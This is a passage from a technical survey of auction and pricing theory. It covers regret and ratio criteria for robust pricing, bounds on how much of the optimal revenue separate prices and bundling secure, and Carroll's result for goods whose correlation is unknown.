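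Instead of drawing a price at random, the seller can post a menu of lotteries. Under the ratio rule, a buyer with value v gets the good with probability (1 + ln v)/3 and pays v/3 on average, and the menu lists these pairs. Eren and Maglaras suggest also reading the probability of each price as the share of a sales season that a shop spends at that price, starting high and marking down.

A rule's revenue also depends on where the value actually falls:

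| Value | Price of 1 | Ratio rule | Regret rule | Rev(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.28 | 5 |
| 7.39 | 1 | 2.46 | 4.67 | 7.39 |
| Uniform on [1, 7.39] | 1 | 1.40 | 1.71 | 2.14 |

If the value is uniformly distributed, the regret rule earns 80 per cent of Rev(F), the ratio rule 65 per cent and a price of 1 only 47 per cent. The ratio rule's guarantee of one third is therefore a poor guide to how it usually performs. The rule earns exactly a third of the full surplus under every distribution. That is more than a third of Rev(F) whenever a seller who knows the distribution cannot capture the full surplus.

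### Measuring regret against Rev(F) or the full surplus

Allowing uncertain values doesn't change these results because Rev(F) is convex in F. Each mechanism's revenue is linear in F, and Rev(F) is the maximum of these linear functions at each F. So Rev of a mixture is at most the weighted average of Rev over its parts. In the earlier example, Rev was 1 under F and under G but only 2/3 under their mixture.

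For a fixed mechanism, regret is Rev(F) minus a linear function of F, so it is convex too, and regret under a mixture can't exceed the highest regret among the mixture's components. Every distribution is a mixture of point masses, so if the ambiguity set contains them all, one of them is a worst case, or arbitrarily close to one. At a point mass, Rev(F) equals the full surplus, so regret is the same against either benchmark, as the opening section showed for Zhang's model. The ratio works the same way, because a mechanism that earns at least ρv at every v earns at least ρ times the full surplus under any F, and hence at least ρ·Rev(F).

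The two benchmarks still lead to different worst cases. When h = e², Nature's equal-revenue distribution has a full surplus of 5.44, and both Rev(F) and the regret rule's revenue are 2.72. Under this distribution the regret rule misses half the full surplus but has no regret against Rev(F), since a seller who knew the distribution could do no better. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2022) conclude in *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design* that, in general, regret against Rev(F) can't have a saddle point with a single distribution unless the seller can avoid regret entirely, because she could reply to that distribution with its optimal mechanism. Nature therefore has to randomise over distributions, which makes such problems much harder to solve when the ambiguity set doesn't include point masses.

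The two benchmarks can also give different amounts of regret if the seller knows more about F. If she knows that the value is uniform on [0, 1], the best price has no regret against Rev(F). Its regret against the full surplus is 1/4, and no mechanism could reduce that regret.

*Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) studies a seller who knows from past data how values are distributed above some level λ but not below it. The paper measures regret against the optimum for each distribution that fits the data. In a one-buyer version, the buyer's value is uniform between 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/2, and the seller knows only that it is otherwise below 1/2. A price of 1/2 earns 1/4. In the worst case for this price, the values below 1/2 are all just under 1/2, so a slightly lower price would have earned almost 1/2. The seller's regret is about 1/4 against Rev(F) and about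 3/8 against the full surplus, which includes an extra 1/8 that even a seller who knew F could not have collected.

Regret against the full surplus includes such unavoidable losses, but this benchmark is practical because one can compute it from the buyer's reported values alone, as Anunrojwong and colleagues point out. This matters more with several goods, where the full surplus is the sum of the goods' average values and Rev(F) may be too hard to compute.

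### Scale, caution and the location of zero

Hartline argues for the ratio because guaranteed revenue and regret depend on scale. In the example, if the seller looks at guaranteed revenue, the worst case for a price of 1 is a value of 1, where there is little to gain. The worst case for regret includes a value of h, where there is most to lose. The ratio rule earns the same share at every value. As the lower limit falls to zero, so does the best guaranteed revenue, and as h grows without limit, so does regret.

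Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2025), in *Scale-robust Auctions*, add an argument for the ratio based on commissions. In their example, estate agents charge about 6 per cent of a house's price, and app stores take 15 or 30 per cent of each sale. Sellers who pay such fees already count the cost of an intermediary as a share of revenue, and could count the cost of an all-purpose mechanism the same way. This is a good reason for a platform to use the ratio when it offers one mechanism for many kinds of sale. The argument is weaker for someone selling a single item who knows roughly what it is worth, because that seller cares more about the amount of money lost than the percentage.

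A seller who uses the ratio still needs information about scale. With one buyer, the best guaranteed ratio is 0.30 for h = 10, 0.18 for h = 100 and 0.13 for h = 1,000, and it is zero with no limits on the value. A second bidder can supply this information. Hartline and colleagues study two bidders whose values are independent draws from the same unknown regular distribution. Their mechanism runs a second-price auction about 81 per cent of the time, and otherwise offers the good to the higher bidder at about 2.45 times the lower bid. It guarantees 52.4 per cent of Rev(F) at any scale, because every price is a multiple of a bid. They also prove that if the ambiguity set contains every rescaling of each of its members, the seller can use only scale-free mechanisms like this one without lowering the best guaranteed ratio.

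Economists often object that a ratio depends on where zero is set. Adding a constant to a player's payoff changes ratios but not how the player should behave. If the seller in the example also earns 5 from parking, whether or not she sells the good, a price of 1 guarantees 48 per cent of the best possible income instead of 14 per cent, but its regret is still 6.4. Hartline replies that selling has a natural zero, the outcome with no sale and no revenue. This answers the parking example, but the ratio still depends on whether the seller measures revenue or profit. If the good costs 0.9 to supply, its value net of cost lies between 0.1 and 6.49, and the best guaranteed share of profit is 19 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when supply is free.

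The usual objection to guaranteed revenue is that it is too cautious, since the lowest possible value alone determines the price. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) argue in *Procurement without Priors* that this dependence on the lowest value also makes the guarantee fragile. If the value can fall even slightly below the assumed minimum, the guarantee drops to zero. The ratio rule has the same weakness, because its lowest price is also 1. When the seller knows only an upper limit, every mechanism guarantees zero, so the score can't help her choose.

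Bergemann and colleagues defend guaranteed revenue for problems in which the unknown part of F, such as the correlation between the values of several goods, does not affect the scale. The full surplus is then the same for every distribution in the ambiguity set, so no single low-value case determines the answer. In the example with two goods worth 1 or 2, the full surplus is always 3 and separate prices guarantee 2 of it, so the criterion is not overly cautious here.

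Regret gives a useful answer even if the value may be zero. For values between 0 and 1, the seller draws a random price between 1/e ≈ 0.37 and 1, and her regret is 1/e. Bergemann and Schlag explain that this rule excludes low-value buyers because they can't cause much regret. Zhang shows that with several goods and known upper limits, separate random prices minimise regret. But the prices depend on the highest possible value, so the seller has to get the upper limit right. Anunrojwong and colleagues calculate that if she assumes a limit of 1 and the true limit is b > 1, her regret is 1/e + b − 1. With b = 1.2, her regret is 0.57, compared with 0.44 if she had known the limit. If the true limit is 0.8, her regret stays at 0.37 when it could have been 0.29. These losses grow gradually, whereas a small error in the lower limit can reduce guaranteed revenue to zero.

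### A rule that does fairly well on all three scores

A single formula covers all three scores. The seller chooses a mechanism to maximise the smallest value of M(F) − λ·S(F) over the possible distributions F, where M(F) is the mechanism's revenue, S(F) is the full surplus and λ is a number from 0 to 1. Bergemann and colleagues credit the idea to Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes. Setting λ = 0 gives guaranteed revenue, λ = 1 gives regret, and the ratio corresponds to the λ at which the best attainable value is zero. In the example with h = e², the best values are 1 at λ = 0, zero at λ = 1/3 and −2.72 at λ = 1.

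*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* measures how much a seller loses on the other scores by optimising for one. Suppose she knows the mean of the value and an upper limit on it. In the worst of the cases tested, the rule with the least regret achieves only 45 per cent of the best guaranteed revenue and 44 per cent of the best guaranteed ratio. The rule with the best guaranteed ratio has regret close to the minimum, but it may secure only 68 per cent of the best guaranteed revenue. A rule designed for all three scores reaches at least 92 per cent of the best attainable result on each.

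Such compromises are less attractive if the seller knows only the limits of the value. The paper's figure for this case is 58 per cent. With h = e², a similar calculation gives about 60 per cent, from the following rule:

| Price | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| Between 3 and 5.64 | 13% |
| Between 5.64 and 7.39 | 27% |

This rule guarantees revenue of 0.60 and a ratio of 0.20, and its regret is 4.5. It improves on a price of 1, which scores 41 per cent by the same measure, and on the ratio rule, which scores 33 per cent. But giving each score an equal percentage is a choice about how to weigh them, and a seller who cares about regret might reasonably refuse the compromise, since 4.5 is only slightly below the ratio rule's 4.9 and well above the attainable 2.7.

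### Distributions near an estimate, and fixed revenue targets

A seller with some data can use a smaller ambiguity set, made up of distributions close to her estimate of F. Bergemann and Schlag (2011), in *Robust monopoly pricing*, find that she then sets a lower price than if she were certain of the estimate, whether she maximizes guaranteed revenue or minimizes regret. This makes sense because, as shown earlier, pricing slightly too high can lose far more revenue than pricing slightly too low. An earlier version, Bergemann and Schlag (2005), shows that a single price maximizes guaranteed revenue, while minimizing regret always requires a random price.

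She still has to decide how close is close enough. If the ambiguity set is too small, it may leave out the true F, and if it is too large, she is back to excessive caution. *From Optimization to Satisficing* replaces this decision with a revenue target τ, which must not exceed Rev(P₀), where P₀ is the seller's estimate. She then chooses the mechanism M with the smallest k for which

τ − M(P) ≤ k·d(P, P₀) for every distribution P on [0, 1].

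Here d(P, P₀) is the area between the graphs of the two distribution functions. The method, called robust satisficing, allows a larger shortfall from the target the further the true distribution is from the estimate, and k is the shortfall allowed per unit of distance.

For example, suppose the seller estimates that the value is 1 and sets a target of 0.8. With a single price, her best choice is 0.8, but if the value is just below 0.8 she sells nothing. She is then short by 0.8 at a distance of 0.2, so k = 4. She can reduce k to about 2.15 by drawing a price p between 0.63 and 1 with density 2.15/p:

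| True value | Fixed price of 0.8 | Random price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 |

The random price avoids a sudden loss of all revenue, but it earns less than the fixed price whenever the value is between 0.8 and 1. A seller confident that her estimate is off by at most 0.2 should prefer the fixed price.

*From Optimization to Satisficing* also shows that this method and guaranteed revenue lead to the same family of random prices when both use the distance d, and to the same mechanism when the target and set size are suitably paired. The seller must therefore still choose a number, though a revenue target may be easier to discuss with a manager than a distance between distributions. In the paper's simulations, the target method earned more when most true values were low or when plenty of data kept the estimate close to the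 truth, and guaranteed revenue did better otherwise. The target method uses Rev only to check that the target is feasible under P₀. Unlike regret, it does not compare the mechanism's revenue with what an informed seller could earn under the true distribution.

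## How much of the optimum separate prices or a single bundle secure

A seller who cannot find the best menu, or cannot run one with hundreds of lotteries, can price each good separately or sell them all as one bundle at a single price. Both approaches reduce to one-good problems, which Myerson's theory solves. The seller needs only the marginals F_i to set separate prices, and only the distribution of the buyer's total value, X₁ + … + X_k, to set the bundle price. If the values of the goods are independent, the marginals determine that distribution too.

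Hart and Nisan use a worst-case ratio to measure how much revenue the seller loses by offering only separate prices or a single bundle. Take a class of distributions, such as all those with k independent goods. For each F in the class, the seller chooses the best prices of the permitted kind, and her revenue is divided by the optimum, Rev(F). The guarantee is the lowest such share over the class. The previous section's guarantee was stricter because one mechanism had to serve every F. Here the seller knows F and adapts her prices to it, and only the form of her menu is restricted. Many papers quote the inverse of the share, so a "factor of 2.5" means a share of 40 per cent.

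### Why neither is enough alone

Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2014), in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer*, show the weakness of separate prices with many independent goods, each uniform on [0, 1]. A price of 1/2 earns 1/4 per good, however many goods there are. The bundle does better as the number grows:

| Goods | Separate prices, per good | Best bundle price, per good | Full surplus, per good |
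|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

When there are many goods, a single bundle price can capture almost all the surplus because of the law of large numbers. If a buyer's values for k goods are independent, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their total has mean kμ and standard deviation σ√k. By Chebyshev's inequality, a bundle priced at kμ − t fails to sell with probability at most kσ²/t². If t grows faster than √k but slower than k, then for large k the bundle almost always sells, at a price close to the full surplus. Work by Armstrong and by Bakos and Brynjolfsson established this in 1999.

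The argument holds F fixed while k grows. When F can change with k, Hart and Nisan show that for every large k there are identically distributed goods for which the bundle earns less than 57 per cent of Rev(F). For example, let each good be worth 1 with probability 1.256/k and 0 otherwise. Separate prices of 1 collect the full surplus, 1.256. The number of goods the buyer wants varies widely relative to its average of 1.256, so a bundle price of 1 or 2 earns only about 0.715.

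With goods that differ, the bundle can do far worse. Hart and Nisan prove that it may earn only a fraction 1/k of the optimum, which happens when the goods have values on very different scales:

| Good | Value, if not zero | Probability | Revenue on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1 |

Separate prices earn 3, again the full surplus. A bundle price of 100 sells about 1.01 per cent of the time, and nearly all those sales go to buyers who want only good 1. At a price of 10,000, the seller loses those buyers in order to charge the rarer ones more. A bundle price can suit only one of the three scales, and none earns more than 1.01.

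### Two goods

Hart and Nisan have a short proof that separate prices secure at least half of Rev(F) for two independent goods. Let r₁ and r₂ be the revenues from the best single-good prices. For any menu, consider the buyers who value good 2 at a fixed z and good 1 at least as much. If the seller kept good 2 and cut each option's price by z times the option's chance of including good 2, these buyers would choose as before. The result is a mechanism for good 1 alone, so it earns at most r₁ from them.

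The price reductions are at most z for each buyer who values good 1 at z or more, so their expected total is at most z·Pr(X₁ ≥ z). Selling good 1 alone at price z would earn that amount, so the reductions also total at most r₁. The menu therefore collects at most 2r₁ from these buyers and, by the same argument, at most 2r₂ from the others. The argument needs independence because the distribution of X₁ has to be the same for every z.

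For two goods with the same distribution, Hart and Nisan raised the guaranteed share from separate prices to 73 per cent and found an example where they earn 78 per cent of the optimum. In the example, the two goods are independent and have the equal-revenue distribution from the opening section, so any separate prices from 1 upwards earn 2 in total. A bundle price of p ≥ 2 earns 2 + 2·ln(p − 1)/p, which peaks at about 2.557 when p is 4.59, and Hart and Nisan prove that no menu earns more.

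Giannakopoulos and Hahn have shown that this example is the worst possible. For two independent goods with the same distribution, Rev(F) is at most (1 + w) · SRev(F), where w ≈ 0.2785 solves w·e^(w+1) = 1. If each value must be 0, 1 or 2, the worst ratio is 1.125. Two goods worth 1 or 2 with equal probability attain it, since the optimal revenue is 2.25 and selling them separately earns 2.

### Core and tail

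With many goods, the better of separate prices and a single bundle earns at least a fixed share of Rev(F), even though either method can do badly on its own. Babaioff and colleagues first proved this for any number of independent goods. Their proof builds on Li and Yao's method of splitting each good's values into a "core" of ordinary values and a "tail" of rare high ones. Li and Yao set each good's cutoff at a multiple of that good's own revenue r_i. The multiple grew with the number of goods, so adding worthless goods raised the cutoffs unnecessarily. Babaioff and colleagues instead use the same cutoff, r = SRev(F), for every good.

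1. *Few goods are in the tail.* A price of r on good i earns at most r_i, so its value exceeds r with probability at most r_i/r. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so on average no more than one good is in the tail.
2. *Split the revenue.* Telling the seller which goods are in the tail cannot hurt her. Once she knows, the price-reduction argument above shows that she earns at most the expected value of the core goods plus the best revenue from the tail goods.
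3. *Bound the tail.* The best revenue from n independent goods is at most n times their separate revenue. Good i therefore contributes at most r_i times the expected number of tail goods, given that good i is one of them. That number is at most 2, so the tail adds at most 2·SRev(F).
4. *Bound the core.* Because core values never exceed r, the variance of their total is at most 2r². If the expected total is at most 4r, it is at most 4·SRev(F). If it is larger, the total rarely falls far below its mean. A bundle priced at two fifths of that mean then sells at least 65 per cent of the time and earns more than a quarter of it.

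The core is therefore worth at most four times the larger of SRev(F) and BRev(F), and the tail at most twice, so the optimal revenue is at most six times the larger of the two. The two methods complement each other because separate prices do badly only when the total value is predictable, which is when a bundle price works.

The factor of 6 comes from loose steps in the proof, such as the use of Chebyshev's inequality. Ma and Simchi-Levi reduced it to 5.2 in a paper first posted in 2015, and that remained the best known factor until 2026.

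### Capped values

The better bounds of Giannakopoulos and Hahn all start from one inequality. Choose any cap c_i ≥ 0 for each good, and let Y_i = max{X_i − c_i, 0} be the part of the value above the cap. For independent goods,

Rev(F) ≤ Σ max{r_i, E[min(X_i, c_i)]} + E[ΣY_i − max Y_i].

The proof uses a flow of the kind described earlier, moving probability downwards in the good whose value exceeds its cap by the most. The last term omits that good's excess and counts all the others in full, so it is positive only when two or more goods exceed their caps. With caps of zero, the inequality reduces to an earlier bound, SRev(F) plus the expected value of everything except the buyer's favourite good. With very high caps, it gives the full surplus.

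If two goods each earn r when sold alone, setting both caps at r makes the first sum at most 2r. No price for either good earns more than r, so each value exceeds r + t with probability at most r/(r + t). Both values exceed r + t with probability at most r²/(r + t)², and integrating this bound over all t > 0 gives r. Hence Rev(F) ≤ 3r, which is 1.5 times SRev(F). Without caps, the same calculation gives a bound of 4r, which only repeats the one-half guarantee.

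For k goods, this calculation gives the harmonic number H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Separate prices therefore guarantee 1/H_k of the optimum, which is 67 per cent for 2 goods, 34 per cent for 10 and 19 per cent for 100. A decline of this kind is unavoidable because, with k equal-revenue goods, separate prices earn k, while Hart and Nisan show that the bundle earns an amount proportional to k·ln k.

The bundle stops this decline. If several goods often exceeded their caps by a wide margin, the total would often be high, and some bundle price would earn a lot. BRev(F) thus limits the last term of the inequality, and Giannakopoulos and Hahn obtain

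Rev(F) ≤ (7/6)·SRev(F) + (4/3)·BRev(F),

which is at most 2.5 times the better of the two.

### The other results of 2026

Three groups improved the factor of 5.2 at almost the same time. According to Giannakopoulos and Hahn, researchers at Google were the first to publish, with a factor of 3.52 that their AI system, Cogentic, derived autonomously. Giannakopoulos and Hahn were then finishing a first version with 3.5, and they credit the Google proof with the idea of working with the probabilities that values exceed each level. Next came Huang (2026), in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions*, with

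Rev(F) ≤ SRev(F) + (π²/6)·BRev(F),

a factor of about 2.645. (Huang credits Giannakopoulos and Hahn with a factor of 3 at that point.) Their current version, dated 3 November, has 2.5. They add that AI agents found slightly better constants, which they left out because the proofs were obscure, so 2.5 is not the last word.

Huang also proves that selling only the bundle earns at least half of Rev(F) when every good is regular, without using duality or a core-tail decomposition. The proof considers an auction of the bundle, with no minimum bid, to two buyers whose values are drawn independently from F. The winner pays the lower of the two buyers' total values. Huang shows that this auction earns at least Rev(F), even though the auctioneer knows nothing about F, and at most 2·BRev(F).

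For regular goods, Huang proves that no menu offered to a single buyer leaves less value uncollected than the two-buyer auction does. The auction falls short of a single buyer's full surplus by half the average difference between two buyers' totals. A seller with one buyer faces the same variation in totals. She can charge everyone the same and let buyers with high totals keep the difference, or charge some buyers more, which requires withholding goods from others. Huang shows that the withheld goods are worth at least as much as the variation she avoids.

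The following table gives the best guarantees for independent goods, with the lowest share in any known example.

| Goods | Method | Guaranteed share of Rev(F) | Worst known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any k goods | Better of the two | 40% | 46% |
| Any k goods | Separate prices | 1/H_k | In proportion to 1/ln k |
| Any k goods | Bundle | 1/(k + 1) | 1/k |
| Any k regular goods | Bundle | 50% | 50% |
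| k goods, same distribution | Better of the two | 47% | 84% |
| k goods, same distribution | Bundle | 40% | 57% |
| Two goods, same distribution | Separate prices | 78% | 78% |

### An example where both methods fail

The 46 per cent in the top row also comes from Giannakopoulos and Hahn, whose example improves on Rubinstein's 50 per cent and Huang's 47 per cent. Their example has two groups of goods. Group B contains a huge number of small goods whose total value is almost always close to 4.625, but selling them at separate prices earns next to nothing. Group A contains 3,000 goods that are each rarely worth anything. Selling these at separate prices earns 4.625, but their total value is unpredictable.

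Selling every good separately earns about 4.625, nearly all of it from group A. A single bundle priced at about 4.625 earns about the same, because almost everyone buys it for the sake of group B. Any higher price loses at least as much revenue from lost sales as it gains from the remaining buyers. Selling group B as a bundle and group A at separate prices earns about 9.25, which is essentially Rubinstein's factor of 2 over either simple method. Giannakopoulos and Hahn instead charge an entry fee of 7 for the right to buy from group A, where the goods then cost 0, 1 or 15 each. This raises the total to more than 10.13, or 2.19 times what either simple method earns.

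This menu contains no lotteries. A seller who recognised the two groups would probably think to bundle one and price the goods in the other separately, so the example is more an argument against treating all goods alike than for complicated menus.

### A buyer who wants only one good

For a buyer who has use for only one good, such as someone choosing a hotel room for the night, Myerson's auction directly provides a benchmark. Chawla, Hartline and Kleinberg introduced the comparison in 2007. It replaces the buyer with k competing bidders, called copies, one for each good. Bidder i wants only good i and has the buyer's value for it, and the seller may serve only one bidder. Each bidder has a single number to report, so Myerson's auction, which ranks bidders by virtual value, gives the highest revenue in this setting.

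No list of prices for the original buyer earns more than the optimal auction for the copies. Suppose two rooms are each priced at 0.58 and the buyer values them at 0.9 and 0.7. The buyer takes room 1 and pays 0.58. If the seller gives the copies the same allocation, bidder 1 wins but pays 0.7, because any value below 0.7 would have lost. Competition between the copies can only raise the payment. For two rooms with independent uniform values on [0, 1], the copies' auction earns 5/12, or 0.417, and a price of 0.577 on each room earns 0.385. These prices therefore earn at least 92 per cent of the revenue from any price list.

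Menus with lotteries can earn more than the copies' auction, but at most twice as much if the goods are independent and regular. In the standard flow of Cai and colleagues, the buyer's favourite good counts at its virtual value and the others at full value. Since the buyer receives only one good, revenue is at most the expected positive virtual value of the favourite plus the expected second-highest value. Myerson's auction earns at least the first amount, and it earns at least the second because a second-price auction among the copies earns exactly that.

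Prices can also secure half of the copies' revenue. The seller sets every price at the same virtual value t, chosen so that the buyer finds some good worth its price half the time. She then collects at least t/2 in virtual value from making a sale. She also collects each good's excess over t whenever no other good is worth its price, which happens at least half the time. The copies' auction earns at most t plus the sum of the goods' expected excesses over t. With both steps combined, a price list secures at least a quarter of what any menu could earn.

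For an additive buyer, the seller can serve all the copies at once, so the copies' revenue is SRev(F). Rev(F) can exceed this, as in the example of the goods worth 1 or 2. The additive case also needs the bundle because the buyer can get several goods, whose total value may be predictable.

### Correlated values

All the guarantees above require the goods' values to be independent. Without independence, no fixed fraction of the optimum is guaranteed, even for two goods. *On Infinite Separations Between Simple and Optimal Mechanisms* (Psomas, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2022) describes constructions by Briest and co-authors for three goods and by Hart and Nisan for two, in which the best bundle price yields revenue of 1 and Rev(F) is infinite. Finite versions of these constructions make the gap arbitrarily large.

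A menu with few options cannot close such a gap. Every buyer who takes an option priced at p values the whole collection at p or more, and so would also buy the full bundle at price p. Each option therefore brings in at most BRev(F), and a menu with m options brings in at most m·BRev(F).

A small example shows how correlation lets extra options pay:

| Value of good 1 | Value of good 2 | Probability | Buys | Pays |
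|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9899 | Good 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | Good 2 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.0001 | Both | 5,001 |

The menu earns about 2.49, compared with 1.01 from the best bundle price and 2.00 from separate prices. Each kind of buyer is about 100 times rarer than the one before and values the pair at 100 times as much. With a bundle price, the seller can profit from only one of these groups, as in the earlier example with three scales. With the menu, the seller profits from all of them, because each group wants something different and offering the cheap options leaves the rich buyers little extra surplus.

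One could keep adding rarer and richer buyers, but each must get an option that suits them much better than all the cheaper ones. With one good, the only way to improve an option is to raise the chance of getting the good, and that chance cannot exceed 1, so the total gain is limited. With two goods, lotteries can also vary the mix of goods, and Hart and Nisan find an endless sequence of buyers and lotteries whose contributions add up to infinity. Psomas and colleagues prove the converse, that every distribution with an infinite gap contains a sequence of buyers that allows such a construction.

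These gaps depend on the seller's power to limit each buyer to one option. In the table, the pair costs 5,001, but the two goods cost only 101 if bought separately. If the richest buyers could make two purchases, revenue would fall to 2.00. Psomas and colleagues cite a result by Chawla and co-authors that, when sellers cannot prevent repeat purchases, separate prices secure a share of the best revenue that shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln k, whatever the correlation.

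The gaps also require values on very different scales. If the buyer's total value always lies between 1 and h, pricing the bundle by the ratio rule from the previous section earns a share 1/(1 + ln h) of the full surplus under any correlation, and the best bundle price for F earns at least as much. That share is 30 per cent if the highest total is 10 times the lowest. The shortfall from separate prices is also limited, because Babaioff and colleagues prove that BRev(F) is never more than 5·ln k times SRev(F), even for correlated goods.

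### A seller with one particular distribution

Hart and Nisan argue that a guarantee covering every distribution is useful even to a seller who knows F. Simple prices are easy to find, but knowing F does not tell her the best menu, so she needs to know how much she might be missing. This is a fair reason to want an upper limit on her loss, but for a given F she can usually find a much tighter limit than the worst case over all distributions.

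Even the two simple revenues narrow it down. The figure of 40 per cent applies only when SRev(F) and BRev(F) are equal. For independent goods, the inequalities of Huang and of Giannakopoulos and Hahn give the following guarantees, using whichever is tighter:

| Revenues | Better method | Guaranteed share of Rev(F) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prices earn 10 times as much | Separate prices | 86% |
| Separate prices earn twice as much | Separate prices | 55% |
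| Equal | Either | 40% |
| Bundle earns twice as much | Bundle | 52% |

Huang's inequality gives the tighter of the two bounds when separate prices earn at least about 1.9 times as much as the bundle, although its worst-case factor is larger.

The seller can get a still tighter guarantee by putting her own distribution into the bounds. For two independent goods, uniform on [0, 1], caps of 0.293 limit Rev(F) to 0.618. The best bundle price earns 0.544, so she knows she has at least 88 per cent of the optimum. The true share is 99 per cent. Nobody knows the best menu for 100 such goods, but since uniform goods are regular, Huang's theorem limits Rev(F) to the expected value of the lower of two independent buyers' total values, which is about 48.4. A bundle price of about 44.5 earns 43.2, or at least 89 per cent of the optimum.

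## When each good's distribution is known but the correlation is not

The limits just computed for 2 and for 100 uniform goods hold only if the goods' values are independent. A shop that has sold each of its products for years may know every marginal F_i but not know whether customers who value one product highly also value the others highly. Its ambiguity set then contains every joint distribution with those marginals. Separate prices earn SRev(F) whatever the correlation, because that revenue depends only on the marginals.

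Carroll proved in 2017 that no mechanism guarantees more revenue than selling each good separately. The best guarantee is the sum of the single-good Myerson revenues, for any marginals and any number of goods, even if the seller can use lotteries, bundles and discounts. A seller without "enough information to know how to bundle" should therefore sell separately.

Separate prices earn the same amount under every correlation, but this alone does not prove the theorem, because the revenue of some bundling menu could vary with the correlation and still always exceed SRev(F). Carroll rules this out with the ceiling described earlier, by finding one joint distribution F\* with the right marginals for which Rev(F\*) = SRev(F\*).

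Independence between the goods' values does not make separate prices optimal. In the earlier example of two independent goods, each worth 1 or 2, a bundle earned more than separate prices. McAfee, McMillan and Whinston showed in 1989 that separate prices are almost never optimal for independent goods with continuous distributions.

Carroll points out that a seller with many customers cannot raise the guarantee by learning the correlation from early sales or by asking buyers about one another. If the true distribution is F\*, even a seller who knows this cannot earn more than SRev(F\*).

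### Values that rise together

Bundling works by letting a high value for one good offset a low value for another. The comonotone distribution is therefore a natural candidate for F\*, because it rules this out. Under it, each buyer is at the same percentile z for every good, with z drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The buyer's value for good i is x_i(z), the value at which F_i equals z.

Suppose that each marginal has a positive density f_i, and that each virtual value φ_i crosses zero only once, from negative to positive, at p_i. This makes p_i the best price for good i alone. Take any menu, and let q_i(z) be the chance that it gives good i to the buyer at percentile z. As z rises, x_i(z) rises at rate 1/f_i(x_i(z)). By the same envelope argument as for one good, the buyer's payoff rises at rate

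Σ_i q_i(z)/f_i(x_i(z)).

An increase at percentile z benefits everyone above z, a share 1 − z of all buyers. Subtracting the buyers' average payoff from the average value of the goods sold gives

revenue ≤ Σ_i ∫₀¹ [x_i(z) − (1 − z)/f_i(x_i(z))]·q_i(z) dz.

Since z = F_i(x_i(z)), the expression in square brackets is the virtual value φ_i(x_i(z)). Each q_i(z) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest if the buyer gets good i exactly when x_i(z) is at least p_i. Separate prices p_i produce this allocation and earn SRev(F), so no menu earns more.

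The proof works because, when values are comonotone, buyers can be ordered along a single dimension, as with one good. If all the marginals are identical, the condition on virtual values is unnecessary, because the k goods are then equivalent to a single good with its values scaled up.

### Where the comonotone distribution fails

When the marginals differ and virtual values cross zero more than once, a menu may earn more than separate sales under the comonotone distribution. In Carroll's counterexample, good 1 is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and good 2 is worth 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Good 1 earns 1 at either price and good 2 earns 2 at any of its three prices, so SRev is 3.

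Under the comonotone distribution, the buyer's values are (1, 2) with probability 1/3, (1, 3) with probability 1/6 and (2, 4) with probability 1/2. The seller can offer four options: good 1 for 1, good 2 for 3, both goods for 5, or nothing. The three types buy good 1, good 2 and both goods respectively, and revenue is

(1/3)·1 + (1/6)·3 + (1/2)·5 = 10/3.

The chance of getting good 1 goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1 as the values rise from (1, 2) to (1, 3) to (2, 4). A seller of good 1 alone could not do this, because types (1, 2) and (1, 3) value that good equally. A seller of both goods can get type (1, 3) to buy good 2 instead. She then charges type (2, 4) more for the pair than the sum of the two goods' separate prices.

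The flow method shows why the one-good calculation fails here. If probability flows from (2, 4) to (1, 3) and on to (1, 2), good 1 has a virtual value of 1 for type (1, 2), −2 for type (1, 3) and 2 for type (2, 4). The probability-weighted average of the first two is zero, which is the virtual value of a buyer worth 1 in the one-good problem. A seller of good 1 alone has to treat these two types alike, so only their average matters, much as in ironing. A seller who also offers good 2 can sell good 1 to type (1, 2) but not to type (1, 3). Good 2 has virtual values of 0, 0 and 4, so revenue is at most (1/3)·1 + (1/2)·(2 + 4) = 10/3. The four-option menu reaches this limit and is therefore optimal for this distribution.

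The values in this example are discrete, but Carroll notes that spreading each one over a narrow range makes them continuous. The virtual values are then positive within these ranges and negative between them, so the earlier proof does not apply.

### A distribution that makes virtual values add up

Carroll's general proof constructs a different F\*, with a joint distribution f(x) and a balanced flow chosen so that good i's generalised virtual value depends only on x_i and equals its ironed virtual value in the one-good problem. Separate prices then maximise the virtual surplus of every type. The upper bound splits into one sum for each good. Each sum depends only on that good's marginal distribution, and together they equal SRev(F).

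To achieve this, Carroll lets probability flow only between types that differ in a single good. If λ_i is the optimal flow for selling good i alone, the flow between two types y and x that differ only in good i is

λ(y, x) = f(x)·λ_i(y_i, x_i)/f_i(x_i).

In the formula for the generalised virtual value, f(x) cancels and leaves the one-good expression. The flow must also balance at every type, which gives one linear equation per type, with the probabilities f(x) as unknowns. The remaining step is to show that these equations have a solution whose marginals are the known distributions of the goods.

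Carroll does so by describing a random process whose long-run behaviour satisfies the equations. In the counterexample, a point moves among the six possible types as follows:

- Good 1 moves from 1 to 2 at rate 1.
- Good 2 moves from 2 to 3 at rate 2, and from 3 to 4 at rate 3.
- At rate 1, both goods return to their lowest values together.

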